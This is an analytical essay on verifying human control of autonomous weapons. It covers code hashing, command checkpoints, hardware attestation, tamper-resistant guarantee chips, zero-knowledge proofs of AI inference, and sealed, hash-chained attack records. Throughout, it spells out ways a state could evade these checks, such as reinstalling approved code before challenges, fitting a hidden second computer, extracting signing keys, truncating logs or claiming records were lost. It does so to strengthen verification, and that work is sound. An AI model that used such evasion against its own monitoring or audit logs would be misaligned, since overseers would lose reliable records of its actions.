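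Mittelsteadt mainly proposes that inspectors compute a hash of the code they have examined. A hash is a short string of characters, computed from data, that changes if any bit of the data changes. It does not reveal the data, so the inspectors can take it home without taking any secrets. On their next visit they compute the hash again, and if the two differ, somebody has altered the program. Mittelsteadt also imagines a device on the drone that would compute the hash at intervals and transmit it to an observer.

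A matching hash shows only that the program is the one the inspectors saw, so any hidden option they missed is still there. If the autonomous mode depends on a setting stored outside the hashed code, a soldier can turn it on without changing the hash. A different hash is weak evidence of cheating, because a harmless correction to the navigation software changes the hash as thoroughly as a new targeting program does. An army that updates its drones every week would have to submit each version for examination. Software could also be written to report the expected hash instead of the true one. Attestation, a signed statement from a computer's hardware about which software it has loaded, is meant to prevent this.

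Another of Mittelsteadt's proposals is to monitor the drone's computer through the faint radio emissions that its circuits give off as they process code. A sensor on the drone would record the normal pattern during an inspection and alert the inspectors if an unfamiliar pattern appeared later. Unlike a hash, this might reveal that somebody had turned on a mode already in the software, because the drone would start running code whose emissions the sensor had not recorded.

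The sensor is hypothetical, but Mittelsteadt cites research, funded by the American defence research agency DARPA, that used emissions to detect malware more than 99 per cent of the time. He gives no false alarm rate. He acknowledges that ageing chips, nearby power lines and radar jamming could all change the emissions, and jamming is common on battlefields. Catching a cheating state would also be harder than detecting malware, because the state would control both the drone and the sensor's surroundings and could practise until its new program no longer raised an alarm.

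Mittelsteadt also considers scrambling code so that it still runs but people cannot understand it. Inspectors could keep a scrambled copy and later compare it with the drone's software. But DARPA estimated that an attacker would need only about a day to undo the best scrambling methods available when Mittelsteadt wrote.

### Searching for a hidden option

Gubrud (2014), in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, acknowledges that even clearly written and well-documented software can be very hard to interpret, and that a state might deliberately obscure it. Rice's theorem, from the early 1950s, also limits inspection, because it implies that no procedure can decide for every possible program whether it will ever behave in a given way. Engineers can prove how particular programs will behave, but usually only small ones that they have written with the proof in mind.

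Neural networks are even harder to inspect. A network that recognises vehicles consists of a very long list of numbers set by training, and nobody can tell from those numbers how it will respond to every image. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, contrast this with nuclear arms control, where inspectors could tell apart two outwardly identical missiles by measuring neutrons. They find no comparable measurement for AI. They judge that research translating the inner workings of networks into concepts people understand has not produced evidence that experts everywhere would accept as conclusive.

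The premise is convincing if inspectors have to search the whole program. Mittelsteadt's most useful idea is to design the weapon so that they don't have to. The state would divide the drone's subsystems into quarantine zones, which stay secret, and verification zones, which inspectors may examine. Inspectors would assume that every quarantine zone contains AI, then trace the commands that enter the weapon-release subsystem, which is a verification zone. They can certify that a human controls the weapon if every command to fire has to come from a transparent source under human control, but not if one can come from a quarantine zone.

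All commands would pass through a checkpoint, a short program that accepts instructions only from approved sources and is simple enough for an inspector to understand. The checkpoint might let a secret navigation program pass on coordinates but block it from sending a command to fire. The inspector would not need to understand a neural network that recognises trucks, provided its output cannot fire the weapon without a human command.

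This design has weak points. Mittelsteadt accepts that states will keep the operating system secret, so if the checkpoint is a program running under it, the inspector has to trust that the operating system doesn't bypass the checkpoint. Physically separate wiring would be more convincing. Existing weapons are often too interconnected to divide into zones, and he expects states to introduce the design gradually as they develop new weapons. For weapons that dive on their targets, steering into the target is itself the attack, so the inspector would have to examine the flight controls or the detonator as well as any release mechanism.

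A checkpoint on the drone also cannot distinguish a soldier's order from an identical one generated by a computer in the control station.

### Keys and interlocks

A physical key could make it harder for a computer to issue the order. Gubrud and Altmann suggest that the responsible operator and commander each be required to keep personal control of a key containing a code that identifies them. The weapon would not operate without these keys. The interlock, the circuit that blocks the weapon until it receives the codes, could be small and far easier to inspect than a million lines of software. A seal could show whether anyone had opened it.

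NSCAI considered permissive action links as a precedent. These locks prevent anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without authorization, and the United States shared the technology with the Soviet Union in the 1970s. The commission was unsure whether anything equivalent existed for AI. The precedent is also less helpful than it looks, because the owner of a nuclear weapon wants the lock to keep out thieves and rogue officers, while the owner of an autonomous drone might want to defeat it and has the access, tools and time between inspections to do so.

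Even an honest army must decide how often the operator has to use the key. If one turn unlocks the weapon for a whole flight, the key proves only that somebody approved the launch, and the computer may choose every target after that. If each attack requires a fresh turn, the interlock prevents autonomous use as long as nobody tampers with it. But then a drone that loses its radio link cannot attack unless the operator unlocked it just before the link failed. Armies that face heavy jamming would therefore prefer to unlock the weapon at launch, which makes the key much less useful as evidence. Turning the key does not show in either case that the operator looked at the target.

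### How much states would show

Governments have so far given little reason to doubt the prediction that they would find software inspection too intrusive. At the CCW in 2026, Türkiye objected on record to sharing source code. Mittelsteadt hopes that states would accept inspections of a few agreed subsystems if they could keep the others secret. But Miotto (2025), in *The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, thinks it unlikely that states would let others inspect their AI software or admit to its limitations, and notes that experts are unsure whether anyone can test such software reliably.

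Miotto would build on armies' willingness to show their weapons. The Vienna Document requires a state that deploys a new type of major weapon system to demonstrate it to the other participants. A state could demonstrate how AI helps an armoured vehicle navigate while keeping the algorithm and training data secret. However, a demonstration cannot prove that a weapon is unable to attack autonomously. A drone that waits for a human command during a demonstration may still be able to attack without one.

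Observers at an exercise would face the same difficulty unless they could influence what happened. They might ask the army to cut the radio link before the drone had a target. If the drone then found and attacked one, that would prove it could do so without the link, but if it flew home, the test would be inconclusive because the crew might have left the autonomous mode off. Altmann wants a treaty to require states to accept both observers at manoeuvres and inspections of bases. Miotto expects states to consider observation of military activities particularly sensitive and intrusive, and leaves it out of his recommendations.

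Fujimoto and Benz (2026) mainly propose a research programme. They want states to agree on which components, such as code, training data, logs and the numbers inside a neural network, they could share while protecting their secrets. They also hypothesise that the computing power a military AI project uses is a good measure of its risk, and suggest studying this because outsiders might be able to monitor computing power. The hypothesis seems more plausible for large decision-support systems than for a drone's targeting network, which can be small enough to run on a cheap chip. Neither they nor Miotto reports a trial on an actual weapon.

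NSCAI thought its judgement could change, and recommended that the Defense and Energy Departments develop verification technology. It gave the example of weapons that produce authenticatable records of their operation, which inspectors could spot-check if they suspected a violation. Altmann similarly concludes that states should check after a drone attack whether a human controlled it, rather than try to confirm in advance that the drone cannot attack autonomously.

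### Looking for the test programme

Gubrud and Altmann think outsiders could detect some violations before any attack. They argue that a militarily potent autonomous weapon would probably need extensive development and testing under full autonomous control, which a state would find difficult to conceal. Nitze's argument about hidden missiles still partly applies, because engineers have to test the targeting program somewhere.

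The argument is persuasive for a swarm designed to destroy an armoured formation, because engineers would have to test it by flying many drones over open ground. It is less persuasive for a single cheap drone. NSCAI warned that makeshift autonomous weapons built mainly from commercial parts would be particularly hard to control. Engineers can also test target recognition on recorded video, or in flight with a human firing the weapon, so much of the work would look the same as developing a permitted weapon. In wartime, they can test the complete system against the enemy.

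Existing agreements offer little help. The CFE Treaty's limits did not cover weapons being tested as part of their manufacture or used only for research and development. The CCW chair also dropped the paragraph on manufacture and acquisition, so outsiders who found a test programme would have no clear basis in the 2026 elements for calling it a violation.

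## Software attestation: proving which program is running

An inspector who has approved a drone's control program needs to be able to check, months later, whether the drone still runs it. The program could report a false hash of itself, so attestation uses hardware that the program cannot control to report the hash.

### Measuring, challenging and signing

Engineers describe attestation as an exchange between a verifier and a prover. In *Towards Remotely Verifiable Software Integrity in Resource-Constrained IoT Devices* (2024), the prover is an untrusted remote device, and the verifier checks whether the device holds the correct program. Under a treaty, the inspector would be the verifier and the drone's computer would be the prover.

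Attestation starts at the factory, where the chip's maker builds a private key into the chip, a secret number the chip uses to sign messages. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signatures but cannot forge them. *Privaros* (2020), a design for delivery drones, keeps the private key in a "secure world", a part of the processor whose memory the drone's ordinary software cannot read.

When somebody switches the drone on, protected start-up code computes the hash of the next program before letting it run. That program hashes the one after it, and so on up to the control program. The chip folds each hash into a single running value:

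new value = hash(old value, hash of the next program)

Software can add to this value but cannot reset it without restarting the chip, so a program that loads later cannot erase the record of an earlier one.

The verifier then sends a challenge, a large random number it has never used before. The chip signs the challenge together with the running value and returns the result. The random number prevents the drone's owner from recording a good reply and sending it again later, an attack that *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (2026) lists among those a sound scheme must resist. The verifier checks the signature and the challenge, then looks for the running value on a list of approved values. In *Privaros*, the verifier might be an aviation authority, and the reply includes a log of the applications the drone has started. *Privadome* (2022), another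 design for delivery drones, has the operator give the program files to an auditor, who checks that they match the reply.

Companies already use attestation to reassure customers who send private data to AI models. According to *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026), the hardware signs a certificate of the code it is running, and auditors compare the certificate with published hashes of public source code.

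### An approved program and an altered one

Suppose inspectors have examined version 7 of a drone's control program and confirmed that it lets the drone dive on a target only after receiving an order from the control station. They start a drone with this program, find that the running value is 4c91 (a real one would be about 64 characters long), and put 4c91 on their list. In March they send the drone the challenge 58213. The chip signs 58213 together with 4c91, and the drone passes.

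In April a technician deletes the lines that wait for the order, so the drone will dive as soon as its computer recognises a vehicle. At the next start, the operating system hashes the altered program before running it. The hash is different, so the running value comes out as e07b. The inspectors send the challenge 90746, the chip signs it together with e07b, and the inspectors find that e07b is not on their list.

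The technician can't resend the March reply, because it contains 58213. The altered program can't sign 4c91, because it has no access to the key. The technician could still reinstall version 7 before each challenge, if the timing is predictable, or switch the drone off and report a fault. Inspectors would therefore need to challenge drones at random times and limit how many may fail to reply.

### What a valid reply leaves open

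A valid reply proves that the chip holding this key loaded this program when it last started, and that the chip answered after the verifier sent the challenge. It does not prove that the program was still intact when the chip answered, because an attacker might have changed it in memory after the measurement. *Privadome* acknowledges this gap between time of check and time of use. *Privaros* proposes a hardened operating system that would resist some of these changes during flight.

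The reply also covers only the chip that sends it. A workshop could fit a second computer the size of a credit card between the approved computer and the motors. The approved computer would answer every challenge correctly while the second one found the targets and flew the dive. To rule this out, inspectors would have to open the drone and trace its wiring, then do it again after every repair.

Like a plain hash, the attestation measurement may not cover settings and data. The designers can include them, but armies change maps and target lists before every mission, and each change would produce a value the inspectors had never seen. A better design would measure the settings that control human approval separately and require only those to stay the same. The numbers that make up a neural network raise a similar problem, because an approved program that loads new ones may start to recognise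 different objects as targets.

Attestation also identifies a program without evaluating it, so a drone can pass even if version 7 contains a hidden option that the inspectors overlooked. Attestation would be more useful for a small component that inspectors can fully understand, such as Mittelsteadt's checkpoint for commands to fire. A valid reply would then show that the drone had loaded the checkpoint.

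Inspectors might extend attestation to the control station's software to find out whether an order came from a soldier. *Towards Remotely Verifiable Software Integrity* surveys methods that identify a program and also show that a reported result, such as a sensor reading, came from running the expected software on the expected device. These methods could show that the station received a keystroke, but not that a person pressed the key, because somebody could plug in a device that imitates a keyboard.

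Finally, a challenge has to reach the drone. At a front where radio signals are jammed, the drone's last valid reply may date from before take-off, and nobody can challenge it during the dive. The drone could keep measuring itself and store the results, but somebody would then have to recover them and show they were genuine, which is the purpose of a sealed record.

Attestation is therefore most useful for the configuration claim, out of the four. It can also support the claim that a human commanded a particular attack, if the approved program cannot attack without an order and inspectors have ruled out a second computer. It does not show how carefully anyone considered the target.

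### When the inspected party owns the chip

In arms control, the state under suspicion owns the drone, keeps it on its own sites and may control the factory that made the chip. If the factory kept a copy of the private key, or a laboratory extracts the key later, an ordinary laptop can sign valid replies for a drone that is running a different program. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, identify key extraction as the main security problem for chips that would report their own location to a treaty body, because anyone who extracted a chip's key could fake its location. They could also use the key to fake the report of which program the chip is running.

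Researchers with physical access to the hardware have defeated commercial attestation. Scher and Thiergart warn that existing AI chips may not withstand well-resourced states. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) write that commercial designs tend to fall short because chip designers prepare for weaker attackers than a state and hurry to get new chips to market, and because most buyers cannot judge how secure a chip is. A compromised key may leave inspectors worse off than having no attestation, because a false claim would carry a valid signature.

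Using a foreign chip would keep the key out of the army's hands, but an army would hesitate to put an adversary's chip in a weapon because it might contain a hidden way to disable the drone. The adversary would have just as little reason to trust a chip that the army had made for itself, since attestation moves trust to the chip vendor's keys and firmware and to the chip's resistance to leaking secrets (Song, 2026, *FlashProve-Next*).

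### Tamper-resistant guarantees

Aarne and Petrie propose hardware that rival states could both trust. Their report is the last of three on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEGs), which the British research agency ARIA commissioned. A flexHEG puts a guarantee processor alongside an AI chip inside a secure enclosure. This processor lets others verify claims about what the chip has done, and it may also restrict what the chip can do next. The device disables itself if it detects tampering.

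States that distrusted each other's engineers could design the hardware together and justify every choice. Or each of two blocs could supply its own guarantee processor, and the device would lock if the processors' outputs differed. Each bloc could also supply an enclosure, with one placed inside the other. International staff would watch the factories and extensively test perhaps one in a thousand finished devices.

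If each device is sampled with probability p and n devices are compromised, the chance that the sample contains at least one compromised device is 1 − (1 − p)^n. Aarne and Petrie calculate that sampling one device in a thousand would have a 63 per cent chance of catching a batch of a thousand compromised devices. Sampling is therefore a deterrent to a state that wants to train a powerful model in secret, because it would need many compromised chips. But at the same sampling rate, a state that wanted only 50 compromised drones would have a 95 per cent chance of avoiding detection.

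Aarne and Petrie briefly suggest that states may wish to prove to one another that their drones require a human in the loop. If the device only verifies this requirement, its owner can stop the verification and break the commitment at any time. They think such an arrangement could still be stable if both sides want it and each can respond in kind. That seems plausible between rivals at peace, but much less so once they are at war. A device that enforced the requirement would give a stronger guarantee, and it would keep working after the drone lost its link, when a remote verifier can no longer send challenges. Aarne and Petrie call the idea "still quite speculative".

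One open question is whether anyone can turn an arms control commitment into rules that a machine can check without exposing the rest of the weapon's configuration. To enforce a rule that a human must approve each attack, the processor has to recognise both approvals and attacks in streams of data. Aarne and Petrie observe that a chip can hardly determine whether it is controlling a drone at all, let alone whether the drone is dropping packages or bombs.

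The other question is how to build the chip into a drone so that the owner can't easily swap the chip for an unrestricted one when war breaks out, and how other states could confirm this without learning too much about the weapon. This is probably the harder question, because armies want drones they can repair quickly near the front. If soldiers can replace a drone's computer in ten minutes, they can remove its restrictions just as quickly.

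### Why data centres are the easier case

Researchers have developed these ideas mainly for agreements about training and running large AI models. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six largely independent layers of verification. One uses security features built into AI chips. Two use devices attached from outside, one with taps that copy the data passing between chips and the other with sensors that measure physical quantities such as power use. The last three rely on whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and the work of intelligence agencies.

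Much of the scheme's advantage comes from covering only activities that use thousands of high-end chips for several months. Inspectors can subtract the computing time a site's declared work needed from the total available and check whether enough is left for a violation. A few missing chips make little difference. But an autonomous attack may need less than a minute on one cheap chip, which is far too little for any such accounting to detect.

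A data centre also stays in one place and communicates mainly through cables. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose putting taps on every cable carrying information in or out, in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*. The taps would compute hashes of all the traffic, and an auditor could later demand the original data and have a secure facility check it. The design needs no processor that both sides trust, and they expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a few engineers working for a few months. An equivalent for a drone would have to record its camera input and motor activity while the drone was flying and in its owner's possession.

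Scher and Thiergart note that inspection visits and security cameras can often replace technical methods that are not ready. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection of data centres as deployable now, although it is labour-intensive and cannot monitor a site continuously. Inspectors could also rerun part of a declared computation weeks later and compare the results. After a strike by a loitering munition, however, the computer they would want to examine may have been destroyed on the other side of the front line.

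Verification is easier in data centres, but still difficult. Baker and colleagues expect states to be able to circumvent the layers based on chips and external devices until engineers make substantial progress. David (in Somerville), who claims no expertise, judged in a survey on the forum LessWrong, *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (2026), that the technical tools were still not ready in December 2026.

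The verification layers that depend on people transfer best to drones. People have to write an autonomous targeting mode, install it and train soldiers to use it, and any of them might talk. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, but are unsure how well they work, which depends on how many accomplices a violation needs and how loyal they are.

### Proving the computation itself

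Cryptographers can check a computation without trusting the chip that performed it. In a zero-knowledge proof, the owner of a secret model proves that the model produced a certain output from a certain input, without revealing anything else about it. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with limits on the pace of AI development.

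*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains the main steps. The owner first publishes a commitment, a short code that locks in the model's weights (its numbers) without revealing them. Then they rewrite the computation as equations in the arithmetic of remainders after division by a large prime. Most of a neural network's computation is multiplying tables of numbers, and each entry in the result is a long sum. A method called sumcheck lets the verifier check a sum of 2^n terms in n rounds, so a sum of about a million terms takes 20 rounds.

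In each round the prover sends a polynomial and the verifier replies with a random number, which fixes the claim the prover must support in the next round. A prover who starts from a false sum has to send a false polynomial. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points, so if the verifier draws from F possible numbers, the chance that the false polynomial matches the true one at the chosen number, letting the prover escape detection, is at most d/F. In *Sable*, a recent system described below, F is about 2^124, so this chance is negligible.

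The difficulty is the prover's workload, because the prover must account for every intermediate value in the computation. In 2024 a system called zkLLM took 986 seconds to commit to a model with 13 billion parameters and another 803 seconds to prove one pass through it, according to *DiFR* (2025). Xia and colleagues give the input length as 2,048 tokens, the word fragments that language models process.

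Provers have since become much faster. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reports proving 4,096 tokens of a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor. That is about 17 times as fast per token as zkLLM, for a model more than twice as large, though part of the gain comes from newer hardware. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the system handles a 400-billion-parameter model at about 110 tokens a second. But FlashProve processes 24 requests of 1,024 tokens at once, so at that rate a batch takes about 220 seconds. Checking one proof takes about 17 seconds more.

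A drone has far less time and equipment. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone that picks out a truck from 500 metres away hits it 18 seconds later. Solberg's proofs take 41 to 50 times as long as the computation they cover. If the same ratio applied to a targeting network that ran throughout those 18 seconds, the proof would take 12 to 15 minutes on a machine as powerful as the one that ran the network. Solberg's prover also needs up to 188 gigabytes of ordinary memory in addition to the graphics processor's own. On ordinary processors, proofs are slow even for small models. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) measured a proof time of about 104 seconds for the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, using 32 processor threads and an input of only 16 tokens.

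A rule that required a proof before each attack is therefore impractical for now, and a drone that destroys itself cannot finish one afterwards. But if the drone has sent its camera images home, the army can produce the proof later. Song notes, however, that a proof in *FlashProve-Next* is about whether the provider possesses a valid record of the computation, "not about which GPU executed what". An army could run the approved network in an office after the strike, on a genuine or invented image, and prove that the network produced the output. The proof would not show that the drone ran that network, that the image came from its camera, or that the output triggered the dive.

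The proof may cover a slightly different network from the one deployed. Solberg's system uses a version of the model converted to whole numbers, whose top choice for the next token matched the original's at 86.3 per cent of positions. The army would have to run the converted version on the drone for the proof to apply. Song avoids the conversion by checking random samples of the original computation, but at the default settings a provider can skip just under half of the computation and still pass. That may be acceptable for catching a company that substitutes a cheaper model, but a single false output can make a drone hit the wrong truck.

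These proofs look more useful in peacetime, when speed matters less. In Liang, Guo and colleagues' *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a developer commits to a model before the auditor chooses the test questions, so the developer can't adapt the model to the test. Proving the main operations for a 13-billion-parameter model with 512 tokens took 131 seconds, and checking the proof took less than half a second. An army could similarly commit to a drone's secret targeting network, let an inspector choose photographs of ambulances and fire engines, and prove how the network classifies each one. The inspector would still not know whether the drone can attack without an order. To confirm that the drone runs the tested network, the inspector would also need attestation, which requires a key that the drone's owner can't extract.

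## Sealed records of each attack

Attestation can show which program a drone loaded, and a cryptographic proof can show how its network classifies a photograph, but neither shows that a person ordered a particular strike. To check that, an outsider needs a record of the strike, and usually only the army that carried it out can make a full one. Gubrud and Altmann proposed in 2013 that armies record every attack by a remotely operated weapon, keep the records, and give a treaty body a hash of each one. If somebody later alleges that a drone chose its own target, the army can disclose the record, and the hash will show whether anyone has changed it.

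The proposal is based on a rule that an accountable person must select the target and decide to engage it in every attack. Gubrud argued in 2014 that it may be impractical to verify a ban on autonomous weapons as such, but possible to verify a duty of human control. Inspectors verifying a ban have to find a hidden option in the software, but a duty of human control requires the army to produce a record of a human command for each attack, and an attack without one is suspect.

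### The recorders and the glass boxes

The operator's console has a recorder, which Altmann's 2024 restatement of the scheme calls a black box. It stores the video and other data that the operator saw, a video of the operator's hands on the controls, the commands the console received and issued, and the identities of the operator and the commander. Only a short segment matters, from just before the operator selects the target until shortly after the command to attack. A black box on the weapon records each missile launch or gunshot and its time. The army keeps both recordings.

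The console and the weapon also each have a glass box, a device with openly known hardware and software that stores hashes and times. The console's glass box stores the hash of the operator's record and the time of the command to attack, a pair that Gubrud and Altmann call a "use of force identifier". The weapon's glass box detects the firing with its own sensor, through a signal from the weapon, or both, and stores the time of firing and a hash of the weapon's data. Immediately after the attack, the console sends its identifier over the radio link to the weapon's glass box, which stores a copy. The copy is evidence that this weapon was in contact with this console at the time.

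The army would register all its remotely operated weapons with the treaty body. The body's inspectors would visit periodically to check that the glass boxes worked and copy their contents. Altmann adds that the control stations could send their lists to a national server, so that the treaty body could download them more often over a secure channel.

How soon the body gets the hashes matters because the army has the glass boxes until then. If its engineers managed to open one, they could replace a record and its hash together unnoticed, unless the body already had a copy of the hash. In *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime*, Oswal and Cadeddu (2026) concede the same weakness in their system for logging what AI agents do. An operator who controls both the database and the signing keys could rewrite the history and sign it again, and only somebody holding an earlier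 copy could tell.

Frequent downloads would create a security risk that Gubrud and Altmann underestimate. Each hash comes with a time, and a list of times for each console shows how often a unit attacks and at what hours. They write that a compromised database would reveal only "strings of gibberish", which is true of the hashes but not of the times. An army might agree to hand over the list a month later, but it would be less willing to do so every evening.

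The body would ask for the original records once they no longer mattered to the fighting. Altmann expects a delay of months, probably not much more than a year. He rejects live monitoring because it would be too intrusive and could help an enemy obtain combat information. Gubrud and Altmann also want the state to be able to disclose only selected details of an attack. A single hash of the whole record would not allow this, because it can be checked only against the whole record. If the console hashed the video, the commands and the identity codes separately, the army could disclose one and withhold the others.

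### Following one attack

Suppose an armed drone carries a missile and returns to base after its mission. The times and codes here are invented. At 14:02:31 the operator marks a truck on the screen, and at 14:02:40 orders the attack. The console's glass box stores the identifier 7d3a with the time of the order. The missile leaves the drone at 14:02:41, and the drone's glass box stores the identifier c09e with that time. A moment later the drone receives the console's identifier and stores a copy. Inspectors copy both lists in May. In November the treaty body asks for the files and computes the hashes of whatever files it receives.

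| Case | Console file | Drone file | Command time | Firing time | What the body can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest record | 7d3a | c09e | 14:02:40 | 14:02:41 | Both files are unchanged, and the command came first |
| Altered record | b815 | c09e | 14:02:40 | 14:02:41 | The console file differs from the one the army sealed |
| Missing record | none | c09e | 14:02:40 | 14:02:41 | The army sealed a console file and has not produced it |
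| Weapon fired first | 7d3a | c09e | 14:02:40 | 14:02:38 | This command did not cause this firing, if the clocks agree |

In the second case, somebody may have cut four seconds of video in which a bus stops behind the truck. The body would learn that the file had changed, but not what had changed or why. A copying error that flipped one bit would also make the hash fail to match, so an honest army has good reason to store several copies.

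The last case depends on the clocks. If the console's clock is three seconds fast, a command given at 14:02:40 is recorded at 14:02:43, after the firing at 14:02:41, and an army that followed the rule looks as if it broke it. An army could also cheat by setting the console's clock slow and sending the command after the drone had fired. If the two clocks can differ by up to three seconds, only a recorded gap of more than three seconds proves which came first. Gubrud and Altmann require the command's time to precede the firing, but they specify no tolerance and no method of keeping the clocks synchronized. Satellite navigation signals are a common source of accurate time, but armies jam them.

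A fairly simple remedy for part of this problem is for the console to send its hash with the command instead of after the attack. The drone's glass box could then use its own clock to record when the command arrived and when the drone fired.

Even if the records correctly show that the command came before the launch, they don't prove that the command caused it. If the operator gave the command at 14:02 and the drone launched a missile at 14:40, the drone may have lost the truck and found another in between. The body would have to watch the videos to see whether the operator chose the vehicle that the missile hit.

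### Weapons that destroy themselves

A loitering munition would destroy its black box and glass box along with the target, so in Altmann's variant for these weapons, the munition immediately sends its pre-attack data to the control station, which computes and stores both hashes.

Suppose a soldier orders a munition to dive on a truck at 14:20:10. The radio link fails at 14:20:13, and the munition explodes at 14:20:19. The station seals the console's record, along with the munition's data up to 14:20:13. Neither record covers the last six seconds, when the tracker could have switched to another vehicle.

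The variant also loses the independent check on the console. Anyone cheating with a drone that returns has to deceive devices in two places, one of which may detect the firing with its own sensor. For a munition, both hashes come from a control station that the army runs, and only wreckage or outside observation can contradict them. A munition that searches for any armoured vehicle with its radio off would send no data at all. That would be suspicious, but jamming a human-commanded munition can produce the same gap.

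For a munition like this, the most informative record may be the order to launch it. By the CCW experts' characterization, it matters whether an officer had identified a particular column of vehicles or only specified a class of target. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for building legal rules into autonomous systems, would have each approval cryptographically affirm the mission plan and register it to the particular machine. A plan sealed before launch could show what the officer had decided. But the proposal's only example of this is a fictional search-and-rescue drone, and it leaves lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper.

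Altmann says that rules for self-destructing weapons still need to be devised. This gap is serious because the scheme is hardest to apply to weapons that armies expect to lose in large numbers. Kallenborn reports that both Ukraine and Russia have built and fielded more than a million drones. Altmann considers the scheme's added cost negligible compared with the cost of developing and maintaining remotely operated weapons. That is plausible for a large drone that flies hundreds of missions, but registering and inspecting hundreds of thousands of disposable drones would take a great deal of work.

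### What a random sample can find

Gubrud envisages states releasing records mainly for inquiries into suspicious attacks, and possibly for a quota of random inspections. For the random inspections, the body would draw entries from the list of hashes it already holds, so the army could not choose which files to show.

If a fraction v of the registered attacks broke the rule, and the body draws n of them from a much larger number, the chance that the sample includes at least one violation is

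1 − (1 − v)^n

If 1 per cent of the attacks broke the rule and the body draws 300, the chance that it draws at least one of those is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 per cent. The chance is slightly higher when the sample is a large part of the total. For example, if there were only 1,000 attacks and ten broke the rule, a sample of 300 would include at least one that did about 97 per cent of the time.

Rare violations are much harder to find. If one attack in a thousand broke the rule, a sample of 300 records would have only a 26 per cent chance of including a violation, and the body would need about 3,000 records to raise that chance to 95 per cent. Examiners would also have to recognise the violations in their sample. If the army staged its records so well that they noticed only one false record in five, a violation rate of 1 per cent would be as hard to detect as a rate of 0.2 per cent, and a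 sample of 300 would expose a violation only about 45 per cent of the time.

These figures also assume that the army produces every file the body requests. Suppose that shelling, fires and broken disks destroy 5 per cent of files. A sample of 300 would have about 15 missing files on average, and anywhere from 11 to 19 would be unremarkable. An army that broke the rule in 1 per cent of attacks could expect three violations in the sample. If it falsely reported those files as lost, the body would see about 18 missing files, which is within the normal range and would not prove a violation.

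The excuse is much weaker if honest losses are rare. If backups reduced them to 0.1 per cent, an honest army would lose three or more files in the sample less than once in 200 audits. Aarne and Petrie similarly observe that plausible deniability about missing AI chips depends on some chips really going missing. A treaty could therefore require several copies of each record in different places, and specify how many losses would count as a breach. Gubrud and Altmann propose neither rule, though they want states to accept wider duties to record and preserve data.

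To investigate a particular strike, the body needs to know which record belongs to that strike. Altmann suggests that it might challenge a state when a drone reacted too quickly for a human, or when a swarm split into more independent groups than the army could plausibly have had operators for. But an identifier contains a time and no location. If an army attacked six trucks within the same minute, it could answer a challenge about an autonomous attack with the record of a human-commanded one nearby. Examiners could compare the video with the site, but dirt roads look much alike. Gubrud mentions that the records might also be tied to places. If the sealed file included the drone's position, the army could keep the position secret until the inquiry and would find it harder to substitute the record of another attack.

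### Attacks that leave no record

Suppose an army makes 10,000 drone attacks in a year. Registered drones make 9,000 of them, all on human command, and unregistered drones make the other 1,000 autonomously. The treaty body can sample only attacks by registered drones, so it will find no violations whether it examines 300 of them or all 9,000, even though a tenth of the army's attacks broke the rule.

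Some gaps arise within the list itself. Engineers often guard against these with a hash chain, which works like the running value in attestation. Each entry's hash also covers the previous entry's hash, so if somebody edits or deletes entry 41, the later hashes no longer match. In *Autonome Waffensysteme*, a study for the German parliament, Grünwald and Kehl (2020) suggest protecting the attack records with a blockchain, which links its entries in a similar way.

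Removing entries from the end of a chain leaves the remaining links intact. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (2025) calls this a truncation attack and describes an adversary who cuts off the latest part of a log to hide the malicious activity recorded there. Suppose inspectors copied a console's chain up to entry 212 in May. In August the chain ends at entry 240, and every link is intact. The army may have made 28 attacks since May, or it may have made 31 and removed the last three entries. It can't have removed any of the first 212 entries unnoticed, because the inspectors have their own copy.

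Records can also disappear without any dishonesty. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, studied a program that decides whether an AI agent may take an action and writes each decision to a hash chain. In a deliberately weakened version, the program gave its answers before the database had safely stored the records. Over five test runs in which the database crashed, the records of seven decisions that the client had already received were lost, but every chain still passed verification.

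The normal version gives a decision only after it has stored the record. Shaw tested it with 13 kinds of fault, including crashes, network failures and full disks. In 155,946 requests, no decision reached the client without a record. Shaw ran all the tests on one laptop and did not test a power failure, so the result doesn't show that a recorder would survive on a battlefield.

A drone could follow the same rule if its firing circuit stayed locked until a glass box had sealed the record of the command. Gubrud and Altmann's design doesn't require this, and the weapon's glass box receives the console's identifier only after the attack. The lock would prevent most accidental gaps, but a broken recorder would disarm the drone, so armies would probably want an override. Shaw's system has a comparable setting that lets an action go ahead without a decision but first stores a marker of the gap.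 If drones stored such markers, the treaty body could at least count how often each unit fired without a sealed record.

Storing the record before the action can also leave records of actions that never happened. In Shaw's tests, the program recorded 287 decisions for requests that never got an answer, so an auditor could not read the chain as a list of completed actions. A console's record has the same limitation, because a command may never reach the drone. This is another reason to put a glass box on the weapon to detect the firing directly.

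To judge whether a set of records is complete, an auditor needs to know which records ought to exist. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence Coverage for Intent-Bound Execution*, point out that a verifier may authenticate every record it has and still be unable to tell whether the set is complete. They classify a set as complete within a stated scope, incomplete, or of unknown completeness.

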